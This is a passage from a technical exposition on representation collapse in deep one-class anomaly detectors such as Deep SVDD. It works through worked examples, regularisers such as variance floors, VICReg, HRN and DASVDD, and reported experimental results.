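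The proof assumes that the later layers can produce c, and it ignores weight decay. In the example, weight decay adds a small penalty for the weight c/4. This penalty disappears if the last layer has its own bias, because the Deep SVDD objective penalises only weights.

The third proposition concerns activation functions with an upper or lower limit other than zero. The sigmoid,

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

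rises from 0 to 1. Suppose one of the numbers entering a sigmoid unit lies between 0.5 and 2 for every normal example. Give it a weight of 20 and all the other inputs a weight of zero. The unit then outputs between σ(10) = 0.99995 and σ(40), which is practically 1. The next layer can multiply this near-constant by any weight it likes, so the unit does the work of a bias. A larger weight brings the output as close to 1 as desired.

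This imitation works only if a feature has the same sign for all the inputs. If an anomaly gave that feature a value of −1, the unit would output σ(−20), almost 0, and the anomaly would land away from the centre. ReLU avoids the problem because its only bound is zero, and a unit stuck at zero adds nothing to the next layer.

### The design rules and their cost

The propositions imply that, to avoid collapse, the centre must stay fixed at a point other than c₀, the network must have no bias terms, and its activation functions must be unbounded or bounded only at zero. Ruff and colleagues used leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1 instead of replacing them with zero.

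A ReLU network that follows the rules cannot map every input to c. An all-zero input produces zeros in every layer, so the network maps it to the origin instead.

The rules also remove useful functions. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output. If the input is a single reading, a network of any depth can therefore only multiply positive readings by one number and negative readings by another. In the one-weight example, a reading of 3.5 scores 0.25, which is lower than the 0.33 for the healthy reading of 1. With biases, a network could instead compute

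1 + ReLU(x − 3) + ReLU(1 − x).

This network outputs 1 for every reading from 1 to 3, and its output moves away from 1 outside that range. Its training loss is 0, and it gives the readings −5 and 3.5 scores of 36 and 0.25. The constant network, which outputs 1 for every reading, also has a training loss of 0, so the loss cannot distinguish a good detector from a useless one. Removing the biases rules out both networks.

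Later papers criticise the rules for this reason. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) objects that they limit what the network can express, and *MADCluster* (2025) that they can lower performance. But Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) found little difference in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, when they trained Deep SVDD with and without biases, starting from a network already trained to classify photographs. On CIFAR-10 under the one-vs-rest protocol, the mean AUC was 67.9% without biases and 67.7% with them.

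Other tests compared photographs and paintings with copies whose blocks had been shuffled. In four such comparisons, the scores with and without biases differed by at most 1.6 points. The largest gap came with random strokes drawn over photographs, where the one-class version scored 76.5% with biases and 70.2% without, though both figures varied by several points between runs.

These results also show that a network with biases does not always collapse in practice. Chong and colleagues kept the best of up to 30 epochs, judged on a validation set that included anomalies, so the results do not rule out collapse with longer training. At higher learning rates, even the bias-free version collapsed.

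### Near-constant outputs within the rules

The propositions rule out an output that is exactly constant over the whole input space. But a detector fails just as badly if its output is almost constant over the inputs it receives, and bias-free networks can produce such an output.

The data can sometimes act as the missing bias term. If a pixel has the same non-zero value in every image, as in a white border, a weight on that pixel adds a constant to the output. Preprocessing can have the same effect. If it subtracts each image's average brightness and then adds the same constant to every pixel, all images have the same total brightness, so a unit with equal weights on all pixels gives the same output for a cat as for a ship.

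Scaling inputs to equal length also lets a network almost collapse while following the rules. Suppose each input is a pair of measurements scaled to length 1, so that all inputs lie on a circle. A ReLU unit with weights (cos a, sin a) outputs the input's component in direction a, or zero if that component is negative. If 32 such units have directions spaced evenly round the circle, their sum varies by less than 0.5% across inputs. With suitable output weights, the network maps every input to within 0.25% of a centre at 1, and no score exceeds 0.000006. Adding more units reduces the variation further.

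### Whether training reaches the constant

A collapsed solution can exist without gradient descent ever reaching it. In the one-weight example, gradient descent approaches collapse slowly when it starts from w = 3/7 and b = 0, the best solution without a bias, and adjusts both numbers with a step of one tenth of the slope.

| Steps | Mean score of 1, 2 and 3 | Score of −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 9.88 |
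| 50 | 0.0125 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.078 |
| 200 | 0.000008 | 0.0006 |

As the network's output approaches a constant, the faulty reading still scores about 70 times the healthy average at every stage. The AUC stays at 100% until the differences become too small for the computer to store. A user who sets the threshold from the network's current scores on healthy readings can still detect the fault after 200 steps. The scores shrink in proportion in this example, but a deep network can flatten some regions sooner than others and stop ranking faulty readings above healthy ones well before the loss reaches zero.

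A learning rate ten times smaller needs about ten times as many steps for the same shrinkage. Ruff and colleagues trained for 250 epochs on CIFAR-10, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ and then 10⁻⁵, which comes to 6,250 steps per class. With a small rate and a fixed number of epochs, training stops before the optimum, whether or not the user intends it.

De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, make this connection precise for infinitely wide networks. They study detectors that train a network to match a target fixed in advance and score an input by how far the output misses it. In Deep SVDD the target is c, and in an autoencoder it is the input itself. The error splits into components, each with its own strength σ. After training for time τ at rate η, the network has fitted a fraction

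1 − e^(−ητσ)

of each component. With ητ = 10, it has fitted practically all of a component with σ = 1 but only 9.5% of one with σ = 0.01. Early stopping therefore acts as a regulariser by leaving the weak components unfitted. The features of an infinitely wide network do not change during training, so the formula is only a rough guide to Deep SVDD, which learns its features.

De Melo Costa and colleagues also prove that a detector trained to zero loss gives a score of zero to every input in the region its training inputs cover. Two continuous functions that agree on almost all of a region agree on all of it, so the network must match its target everywhere there. Some detectors train on inputs with heavy added noise. These inputs cover the region where anomalies lie, so the theorem implies that the detectors' scores are useless. Deep SVDD trains on clean normal data, so the theorem does not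 apply to anomalies outside the region those data cover.

When Deep SVDD was trained for 100 epochs on six tabular datasets, its AUC was lower at the last epoch than at the best one by 11.9 points on annthyroid, a collection of thyroid records, 3.4 points on cardio, and between 0.3 and 1.9 points on the other four. The best epoch can never be worse than the last, so random fluctuation alone would produce a small gap, and a drop of 0.3 points is not evidence of decline. The drop on annthyroid is too large to dismiss in this way, but a falling AUC does not show whether the representations had become nearly constant or the network had discarded the wrong features.

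Without anomalies, it is hard to choose when to stop training. When De Melo Costa and colleagues trained three other fixed-target detectors for 3,000 epochs, the training loss kept falling after the AUC had peaked, and the best epoch differed between runs by a factor of more than 100. *GradStop* (2024) proposes a stopping rule that uses the network's gradients and needs no labels. On the backdoor dataset, the rule stopped training while detection was still improving. On others, such as wine and Stamps, the AUC fluctuated too erratically for any stopping rule to help.

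Theory of ordinary classifiers gives some reason to expect collapse. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analyse a three-layer network trained with squared error. They prove that when the loss and its gradient are both small, the network gives nearly identical representations to all training examples of the same class, and that gradient descent with very small steps reaches such weights. The classifier still works because its classes remain apart. Deep SVDD has only one class, so the same process would map all its training examples to nearly the same point. However, the theorem covers only training examples and does not determine where the network would place anomalies.

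A flat loss curve doesn't show that the collapse has finished. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) finds that variation within a class evolves under gradient descent independently of whether the training loss has converged.

### Starting weights, weight decay and batch normalisation

Deep SVDD starts from the encoder of an autoencoder, which must give different outputs to different inputs so that the decoder can rebuild them. Training therefore begins far from a constant output. In the example with one weight and one bias, the starting point affects only how long collapse takes, because the loss has a single lowest point. Deep networks have more complicated losses, so a good starting point may lead to a different solution, but the propositions do not guarantee this.

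The effect of weight decay depends on the biases. In a network with biases, it pushes the weights towards zero and leaves the biases alone, so it favours the constant solution. Without biases, it pulls the outputs towards the origin and away from c. With weight decay λ, the best weight in the bias-free example is

w = 12/(28 + 3λ).

At λ = 10⁻⁶, the value Ruff and colleagues used, this is practically 3/7. At λ = 100 it is 0.037, and the healthy readings score between 0.79 and 0.93, while the input −5 scores only 1.40. As λ grows further, all scores approach 1, the squared distance from the origin to the centre. The detector is losing its ability to separate inputs even though the sphere has not shrunk.

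Batch normalisation, which Ruff and colleagues also used, rescales each unit's values to mean 0 and variance 1 within a batch of training examples. This stops a hidden unit from becoming constant across the batch. But the rescaled values average to zero, and so does any multiple of them. For example, the readings 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the designer sets the centre to the average of the first outputs, the centre is 0, and the zero-weight solution is optimal again.

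A leaky ReLU after the normalisation avoids this because it shrinks only the negative values, which raises the average above zero. Batch normalisation usually also has a trainable shift, which acts as a bias, so a designer who follows the rules has to switch it off.

### Collapse onto a line

In full collapse, all representations are the same. In dimensional collapse, they still differ, but only along a few directions, so a network with 128 outputs may give no more information than one with two or three.

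The design rules do not prevent this, and the Deep SVDD objective encourages it. Suppose the last layer is linear and has no bias. Rotating the axes of the output space does not change distances, so we can choose axes that put the centre at (‖c‖, 0, …, 0). Every coordinate except the first then has a target of 0, which zero weights reach exactly for any input. The best last layer therefore sends all inputs, anomalies included, onto the line through the origin and the centre. At this optimum, 127 of the 128 coordinates are always zero, so the detector scores each input using only the first coordinate. Weight decay also favours this solution. How close a trained network comes to it again depends on how long and how fast it trains.

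Losses that compare angles have a similar shortcut. Gui, Wu and Fan (2021), in *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection*, keep a pretrained network fixed and train only one linear layer on top of it. Their loss decreases as the angle narrows between an input's projected features and a combination of its nearest normal neighbours' projected features. They warn that the layer's weights may all go to zero. But the loss also falls to zero if the layer maps every input to a positive multiple of one vector, because all angles are then zero, and the weights of such a layer can be arbitrarily large.

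Dimensional collapse harms a detector if the anomalies differ from normal data in the directions that the network has flattened. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, prove that distance scores then have nearly the same distribution for normal and anomalous inputs. Rescaling the flattened directions, as Mahalanobis distance does, gives limited help when both kinds of input extend almost nowhere along them. Their experiments use classifiers trained on images of a single kind, such as tissue samples or satellite pictures. In six of eight image collections, the effective rank of the 2,048 outputs, which measures how many directions are in use, was only about the number of classes.

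In another experiment, a network trained on varied images was fine-tuned on one kind. During fine-tuning, the effective rank fell and detection errors tended to rise. The labels used to train these classifiers favored keeping some directions in the representation. With C classes, the differences between class averages span at most C − 1 dimensions, so with a single class they span none.

A detector with several centres can still collapse if nearly all inputs gather at one of them. *Latent Cluster Separation as a Regularizer for Lifelong Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a loss that pulls each example towards the nearest of eight centres and pushes the centres apart. On three intrusion-detection datasets, between 98% and 100% of the points in each task ended up at the same centre. The other seven centres spread out but attracted almost no points, because no term in the loss penalises unequal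 use of the centres.

### Recognising collapse during training

The most direct check is to pass a batch of normal examples through the network after each epoch and compute the standard deviation of each output. Values near zero in all outputs indicate full collapse. Whether a value is near zero depends on the scale of the outputs. *A Geometric View of SRC* (2026) points out that if representations have length 1 and p coordinates, the natural standard deviation of a coordinate is about 1/√p. With 128 coordinates this is 0.088, so 0.05 would be unremarkable but 0.0005 would suggest collapse. For outputs of no fixed length, the values before training are a reasonable baseline.

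The spread of the anomaly scores is a second way to check for collapse. The detector has failed if held-out normal examples and obviously foreign inputs, such as random noise or a blank image, receive scores that differ little compared with the usual variation. Small scores alone are not a sign of failure, as the table of training steps above shows. Comparing the scores requires no real anomalies, but passing this test does not show that the detector will catch a worn bearing.

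Neither check reliably reveals dimensional collapse, which requires the covariance matrix of the representations. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_p are the variances along the principal directions. Yang, Kar and colleagues use two summaries:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²
effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ.

Both equal p when all directions have the same variance and 1 when only one direction varies. The next table compares three networks with four outputs.

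| Representations | Variance of each output | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent outputs | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The same outputs, divided by 1,000 | 0.000001 | 4 | 4 |
| Four copies of one output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A user needs both the rank measures and the variances, because the rank measures don't show the overall shrinkage in the second row and the variances don't show the duplication in the third. Intermediate cases are common. For example, if one direction has a variance of 1 and three others each have a variance of 0.01, the participation ratio is 1.06 and the effective rank is 1.18.

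A penalty on correlated outputs cannot replace a penalty on low variance. *VICReg* (2021) is a self-supervised method that trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. A constant output also meets this goal, so VICReg adds one penalty for low variance and another for correlated outputs. Without the variance penalty, the representations quickly collapsed to a single vector despite the correlation penalty, which is zero for constant outputs because their covariance is zero.

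A network's outputs can also have low rank before any training. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) passed 1,000 random inputs with 512 dimensions through untrained ReLU networks and measured how many dimensions the outputs used. The number fell as the networks grew deeper. The rank before training is therefore a fairer baseline than the number of output dimensions.

Collapse in real networks is rarely exact, and a network that seems to be collapsing early in training may recover. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, trained VICReg on CIFAR-10 with different weights on the variance penalty. A simple classifier trained on the collapsed representations still reached 16% to 23% accuracy, against 10% for guessing, because small differences between images remained. When the penalty was barely strong enough to prevent collapse, the runs looked the same as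 collapsing ones for the first 35 to 50 epochs and then recovered. Their final representations had a lower effective rank than those of runs with a stronger penalty.

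## Penalties that make a constant output costly

Ruff and colleagues guarded against collapse by removing biases from the network. A designer can instead keep the biases and add a loss term that should rise when the outputs become too similar. Chong and colleagues proposed two such regularisers for Deep SVDD, one based on random labels and the other on variance.

### Random labels and a variance floor

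The random-label method puts an extra linear layer on top of the network, with k outputs z₁, …, z_k for each input. At every training step, each example gets k fresh labels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The added loss is

L_noise = −(1/(nk)) Σᵢ Σ_q [ y_iq log σ(z_iq) + (1 − y_iq) log(1 − σ(z_iq)) ],

where n is the batch size, y_iq is the random label for example i and task q, and σ is the sigmoid. This is the usual loss for k yes-or-no classification tasks. After training, the extra layer is no longer needed.

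Chong and colleagues reason that a network learning a real classification task has to keep the two classes apart, which prevents collapse across the decision boundary. Random labels should do the same for a boundary that keeps changing. But random labels contain no information about the inputs. The expected loss of an output z is

−½ log σ(z) − ½ log(1 − σ(z)),

which is lowest at z = 0, where it equals log 2, or 0.693. At z = 1 it is 0.813. A network that maps every input to the centre, with an extra layer that outputs zero, therefore minimises this term as well as the Deep SVDD loss. On average, the noise term does not make a constant output costly. It can only disturb training on the way there, because each step's labels push individual representations in random directions.

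The variance method does penalise a constant. It computes

v = (1/(p(n − 1))) Σ_q Σᵢ (φ_iq − φ̄_q)²,

where φ_iq is output q for example i, φ̄_q is the batch average of that output, and p is the number of outputs. This is the variance of each output within the batch, averaged over all outputs. The added loss is

L_var = max(0, d − v),

so there is no penalty while v is at least d. Chong and colleagues started d at 0.1 and divided it by ten every three epochs. After 27 epochs it had fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, so by then the penalty applied only to outputs that were already almost constant.

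### How strong the penalty has to be

Chong and colleagues minimise L_SVDD + μ_t·L_reg, where L_reg is one of the two added losses. They update its weight μ_t at each step by

μ_t = α·μ_{t−1} + β(1 − α)·L_SVDD / L_reg,

with μ₀ = 0, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. If L_SVDD stays at 2 and L_reg at 0.05, the weight rises from 0 to 2, 3.8 and 5.42 in the first three steps and approaches 20. The added term is then worth 20 × 0.05 = 1, half the Deep SVDD loss. The aim is to stop the Deep SVDD loss from dominating early in training without letting the regulariser obstruct the learning of features.

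We can work out how large the weight needs to be for the variance term. The one-class Deep SVDD loss on a batch splits exactly into two parts:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φᵢ − c‖² = ‖φ̄ − c‖² + ((n − 1)/n)·p·v.

With the batch size of 50 that Chong and colleagues used, each unit decrease in v reduces the Deep SVDD loss by 0.98p and raises the penalty by at most μ. The penalty can therefore keep the variance from falling only if μ is greater than 0.98p. They used a ResNet-18, which in its standard form has p = 512 outputs, so μ would have to exceed about 502.

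They also tried a fixed weight of 1. With d = 0.1, a constant output at the centre has a loss of 0.1, whereas a network that keeps v at 0.1 has a loss of at least 50, so the constant is still the best solution despite the penalty.

The adaptive weight works better, but only near the threshold. If the batch average lies at the centre, the weight settles at

μ = 0.5 × 0.98pv / (d − v),

which is above 0.98p only when v is more than two thirds of d. A variance just below the threshold gets a very large weight and rises again. If one big training step takes it below two thirds of the threshold, the weight is too small to stop it from shrinking further. The weight on the noise term also fades during a collapse, because it approaches 0.72·L_SVDD, which goes to zero with the distances. (When v is above d, the variance penalty is zero and the update formula divides by zero, so an implementation needs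 a separate rule for that case.)

### What the experiments found

Chong and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and averaged the results of five runs, again choosing the best epoch on validation data that included anomalies. In their tests with altered images, the detector trained on unaltered pictures of all classes and had to detect copies with random brush strokes or shuffled blocks.

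The table gives the mean AUC of four versions of Deep SVDD with the one-class objective. The strokes are one unit thick on CIFAR-10 and nine units thick on VOC2012 (photographs) and WikiArt (paintings).

| Version | CIFAR-10, one-vs-rest | CIFAR-10, strokes | VOC2012, strokes | WikiArt, strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no biases | 67.9% | 85.7% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| Biases, no regulariser | 67.7% | 85.1% | 76.5% | 83.4% |
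| Biases and noise term | 68.6% | 91.3% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Biases and variance term | 67.6% | 86.0% | 80.8% | 78.5% |

On the one-vs-rest task, all four versions are within one point of each other. The noise version leads by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 strokes, but the standard deviations there range from 3.6 to 7.5 points, and with five runs each, the lead is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Chong and colleagues also chose k for the noise version from eight values by validation performance, which may explain some of its lead.

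The variance term gave the best result on photographs with thick strokes and the worst on paintings. With shuffled blocks, neither regulariser changed the AUC by more than two points from the standard version. Adaptive weighting raised the noise version's score in all four comparisons with a fixed weight of 1. It raised the variance version's score on both sets of photographs with strokes and lowered it on both sets of paintings.

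Other methods beat all four versions on the one-vs-rest task. A classifier trained to recognise geometric transformations scored 87.2%, but only 73.7% on the CIFAR-10 strokes. A one-class SVM on the original ResNet-18 features scored 75.3%, about seven points more than Deep SVDD, which was fine-tuned from the same network. On strokes, Deep SVDD beat the SVM, which scored 66.7%. Fine-tuning thus improved detection of small alterations but made it harder to detect whole objects from other classes.

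In these tests, biases alone did little harm at the low learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the main network. At higher rates, the standard version and both regularised versions collapsed to a single point. The next table shows the soft-boundary results for photographs with 8 × 8 shuffled blocks. At the two higher rates, the scores come from the best epoch before the collapse.

| Version | Rate 10⁻⁴ | Rate 10⁻³ | Rate 10⁻² |
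|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no biases | 76.1% | 67.3% | 58.0% |
| Biases, no regulariser | 76.2% | 66.6% | 64.3% |
| Biases and noise term | 78.4% | 73.1% | 65.4% |
| Biases and variance term | 75.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |

The noise version kept more of its performance than the standard one, which fits the idea that it slows collapse without removing the collapsed solution. In preliminary tests, a small fixed variance threshold prevented collapse at high rates. But Chong and colleagues found that it could severely hinder feature learning, so they let the threshold shrink.

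They also trained all four versions with some labelled anomalies. On CIFAR-10, with anomalies from one other class, the scores rose by about 13 points, to between 80.0% and 81.2%. The regularisers changed the scores by about one point.

### What a variance floor leaves open

If v is above the threshold, the network's output cannot be constant across the batch, but dimensional collapse is still possible because v is the variance averaged over all outputs. With 512 outputs and a threshold of 0.1, one output with a variance of 51.2 meets the threshold even if the other 511 are constant.

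The floor also doesn't determine which differences between inputs the outputs should reflect. If the batch average is at the centre and v is exactly d, the formula above gives a one-class loss of 0.98pd, whatever the network has learned. The choice among such networks therefore depends on the starting weights, weight decay and the path of training. This may be why a fixed threshold hindered learning.

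The earlier example of fan recordings shows how this can go wrong. The healthy recordings had loudness −1, 0 and 1 and a constant pitch of 1, and the centre was 0.8. With a floor of 0.1, a network that outputs

0.316 × loudness + 0.8

meets the floor exactly, since the loudness values have variance 1 and 0.316² = 0.1. It ignores pitch, and its bias supplies the 0.8 that pitch supplied before. Weight decay favours this network over one that uses pitch, because the decay applies to weights and not to biases.

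| Recording | Score without biases or floor | Score with biases and floor |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, (1, 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong pitch, (0, 3) | 2.56 | 0 |
| Far too loud, (5, 1) | 0 | 2.5 |

The network with the variance floor detects the loud fan, which the earlier network missed, but it gives the fan with the wrong pitch a lower score than a healthy fan. Features that all normal examples share contribute nothing to the variance, so a variance floor does not push the network to keep them, even though Deep SVDD relies on them to recognise normal data.

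### Separate floors and uncorrelated outputs

*VICReg* closes the loophole in the average by giving every output its own floor:

variance term = (1/p) Σ_q max(0, γ − √(Var_q + ε)),

where Var_q is the variance of output q in the batch, γ is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁴. Its covariance term,

covariance term = (1/p) Σ_{q≠r} C_qr²,

penalises the covariance C_qr between any two different outputs, so that the network cannot meet all the floors with copies of one output.

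In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, training with neither term collapsed. A simple classifier on the learned features reached 57.5% accuracy with the variance term alone and 68.6% with both terms. These figures measure how well the features separate a thousand labelled classes, so they do not show how well the same terms would work in a one-class detector.

The square root in the variance term keeps the gradient from fading as the outputs converge. Without it, the gradient is proportional to each output's distance from the batch average, so it shrinks as that distance does. The square root divides the gradient by the standard deviation, which offsets the shrinking. The penalty of Chong and colleagues acts on the variance itself, so its gradient does fade.

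Dizayee compared the two forms on CIFAR-10, changing only this part of VICReg and varying its weight. At the default weight of 1, both reached nearly the same accuracy, about 89.5%. The form that penalises variance collapsed at weights of 0.35 and below, whereas the one with the square root still trained at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.003.

By the same calculation, Deep SVDD with 512 outputs and batches of 50 needs a weight above about 502 on separate variance floors to stop the outputs from shrinking to a constant. VICReg's form needs a weight of only about 10, because near collapse it pushes the variance up 1/(2√ε) = 50 times as strongly. With a weight of 25, the outputs would settle at a standard deviation of about 0.023, which is well below the target of 1 but not zero.

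Recent proofs make the limits of these terms more precise. Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, a paper on robot control, compares the cost of a constant output with that of other solutions. A constant output has no prediction error and no covariance, so it costs only

λ(γ − √ε),

where λ is the weight of the variance term. With λ = 25, this is 24.75. The constant stops being the best solution only if some other network costs less, so a positive weight alone does not guarantee anything.

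Lee also proves that if both terms are zero, the batch's outputs vary in all p dimensions. This requires more than p examples, because n examples vary in at most n − 1 directions. A batch of 50 with 512 output dimensions is too small, and so is VICReg's default batch of 2,048 with 8,192 output dimensions, so some penalty always remains in both cases.

Giving VICReg's regularisation terms a positive weight does not guarantee that training avoids settling at a constant output. If all outputs in a batch are equal, their distance from the average is zero, so the variance term has zero gradient. Dizayee's runs also collapsed at positive weights. The claim by Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, that an explicit regulariser with any positive weight prevents this is therefore too strong for VICReg's terms.

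Even the solution that minimizes the loss may use too few dimensions. *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (2023) gives a two-output example in which the minimum of the VICReg loss has only one independent output for a wide range of loss weights. This can happen when one feature agrees well between two views of the same input and the other agrees poorly. Using the reliable feature twice adds a covariance penalty, but that penalty may be smaller than the mismatch penalty from using the unreliable one.

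A newer regulariser, SIGReg, compares the whole distribution of outputs with a Gaussian that has the same spread in every direction. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced it, proves that VICReg's conditions on averages and covariances follow as a special case. In practice, SIGReg can miss dimensional collapse. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports an experiment in which batches with 64 outputs were adjusted to satisfy SIGReg while spanning only 32 dimensions. SIGReg accepted 90% of them as evenly spread.

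Outputs can be spread perfectly evenly and still be uninformative. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves this for networks that predict the representation of a text's continuation from its context. The SIGReg penalty can go to zero while the representation of the context loses all information about the continuation. Similarly, in anomaly detection, a network could spread healthy recordings evenly according to background noise.

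There is little evidence on how these terms affect detection. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026) applies variance and covariance terms to particle collisions. Mean AUC peaked at 90.3% with a variance weight of 25 and varied by only about 0.3 points across the weights tested. But the network was also trained to classify known types of collision, which already requires it to keep different inputs apart.

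### A limit on the slope

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HRN*, use neither a sphere nor a centre. Their network has a single output f(x), which training should make high for normal data, and a low output marks an anomaly. The loss is

mean of −log σ(f(x)) + λ · mean of ‖∇f(x)‖ˢ.

Without the λ term, the loss always falls as f rises, from 0.127 at f = 2 to 0.00005 at f = 10. The network can keep increasing its weights without limit, and anomalies may get high outputs too. The λ term, which Hu and colleagues call holistic regularisation, limits this growth. The vector ∇f(x) contains the slope of f with respect to each input number, and ‖∇f(x)‖ is its length. They chose λ = 0.1 and s = 12, so a length of 0.5 adds 0.00002 to the loss, a length of 1 adds 0.1 and a length of 2 adds 410. This effectively limits the length to about 1. They expected this also to keep the output from depending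 on only a few input features.

Limiting the slope does not by itself penalize a constant output, because a constant has a slope of zero. With a bias, the network could output 20 for every input and have almost no loss. Hu and colleagues write their network without biases and scale each input to length 1. For a ReLU network without biases, the output for such an input cannot be larger than the slope. The best compromise between a high output and a low slope is then about 0.88, close to the average slope of 0.872 they measured on MNIST.

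Even so, a collapsed solution is still possible in theory. The function f(x) = 0.88‖x‖ reaches this best compromise for every input of length 1, and it gives normal data and anomalies the same output. Their MNIST network has only 100 hidden units for 784 pixels, so it responds to at most 100 directions in the input and cannot compute the length of every image. A much wider network could closely approximate that length.

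Hu and colleagues tested the method under the one-vs-rest protocol, with five runs per class. The table gives the mean AUC.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss alone | 55.4% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| Log loss and slope penalty | 80.9% | 76.1% | 55.3% |
| Log loss, slope penalty and input scaling (HRN) | 97.6% | 92.8% | 71.3% |
| HRN with a penalty on squared weights instead of slopes | 91.4% | 90.1% | 66.7% |
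| Deep SVDD | 94.8% | 84.8% | 64.8% |

The slope penalty raises the AUC by 25 points on MNIST but by less than 3 on CIFAR-10, where most of the gain comes from scaling the inputs. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *HRN* (2020), a referee asked how the competing methods would perform with the same scaling. The published comparison therefore does not show how much of HRN's lead over Deep SVDD comes from its loss. The referee also objected that the search for λ and s used information about anomalies. Hu and colleagues tuned both on MNIST and applied them unchanged to the other datasets, so the objection is weaker for CIFAR-10.

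On its own, a squared-error loss scored 76.7% on MNIST, better than the log loss, because its finite target keeps the output from growing without limit. Combined with the slope penalty and input scaling, it reached 97.1% on MNIST and 71.1% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as HRN. When a fifth of the training data were anomalies, HRN lost one point on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on MNIST. Using a feature extractor trained on ImageNet, after removing classes similar to those in CIFAR-10, raised HRN's CIFAR-10 score to 96.6%, a much larger gain than any of these penalties gave.

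HRN's slope limit restricts what the network can compute, which is one of two ways to avoid the collapse that De Melo Costa and colleagues proved for fixed-target detectors. The other is to give up the fixed target. Their detector reconstructs each input as a weighted average of training inputs. However long training lasts, an anomaly outside the region spanned by these averages has a reconstruction error at least as large as its distance from that region, but there is no such lower bound for an anomaly inside it.

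## Keeping the input recoverable

A variance penalty makes a network's outputs differ from one input to the next, but the differences may come from something as uninformative as background noise. Other remedies rule out a constant output by requiring the output to contain enough information to rebuild the input. Some methods train a decoder alongside the Deep SVDD network to rebuild the input. Others use networks that are invertible by construction.

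### Deep SVDD with a decoder

Deep SVDD starts from the encoder of an autoencoder, and *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2019) found that using this pretraining to choose the centre was crucial to its performance. Training then continues without the decoder, so the encoder can lose what it learned. Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, keep the decoder throughout. With encoder h, decoder g and centre c, they

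minimise (1/n) Σᵢ [ ‖g(h(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖² + γ‖h(xᵢ) − c‖² ].

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the one-class Deep SVDD loss, and γ sets their relative weight. The anomaly score of a new input is the same sum computed for that input, so it is high if the decoder reconstructs the input badly or if the input's representation lies far from the centre.

If the encoder outputs the same vector for every input, the decoder can produce only one output. The best choice is the average training example, and the reconstruction error is then the total variance of the data. Because this error penalises collapse, Hojjati and Armanfard allow bias terms and let the centre move, both of which plain Deep SVDD has to avoid.

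Each training batch has 200 examples. Of these, 180 update the encoder and decoder while the centre stays fixed, and the other 20 update the centre while the network stays fixed. For a fixed network, the best centre is the average of the representations. The updates are separate because the centre and the weights have different numerical ranges, and a single optimiser might reduce one part of the loss at the expense of the other.

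γ is the ratio of the reconstruction error to the squared distance from the centre in an untrained network, averaged over the training examples and ten random initialisations. The two terms therefore start at similar sizes, and choosing γ this way requires no anomalies. Its value ranged from 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST to 714 on PIMA, a set of medical records on diabetes.

The next table gives AUCs averaged over ten runs. In the Speech dataset, recordings of American accents are normal and recordings of other accents are anomalies.

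| Dataset | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | Deep SVDD | DASVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.9% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.9% | 88.4% | 84.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 58.1% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| Speech | 61.3% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PIMA | 57.0% | 61.0% | 55.2% | 72.2% |

The Deep SVDD figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 match those of the 2018 paper, which used convolutional networks, whereas DASVDD used fully connected ones. The plain autoencoder is a fairer comparison because it used the same network as DASVDD. Adding the sphere raised the autoencoder's AUC by 15 points on PIMA and 12 on Fashion-MNIST, but by only 3 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on Speech, where DASVDD's AUC varied by about a point between runs. On CIFAR-10, DASVDD was the best of ten methods on only three of the ten classes, and its average AUC was less than two points above that of a kernel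 density estimate on the images.

### When one term dominates

The fan recordings show what each term contributes. The healthy ones had loudness −1, 0 and 1 and a constant pitch of 1. Suppose the encoder outputs w × loudness and the centre is 0. The decoder multiplies this output by v to rebuild the loudness, and always returns a pitch of 1. The training loss is

⅔[(1 − vw)² + γw²].

For a given v, the best encoder weight is w = v/(v² + γ), and the anomaly score becomes

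γ/(v² + γ) × loudness² + (pitch − 1)².

The table gives the scores for v = 3.

| Recording | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, (1, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Wrong pitch, (0, 3) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Far too loud, (5, 1) | 0 | 2.5 | 24.8 |

With γ = 1, the detector catches both faults. The reconstruction error reveals the wrong pitch because the decoder has only produced a pitch of 1, and the distance from the centre reveals most of the excess loudness.

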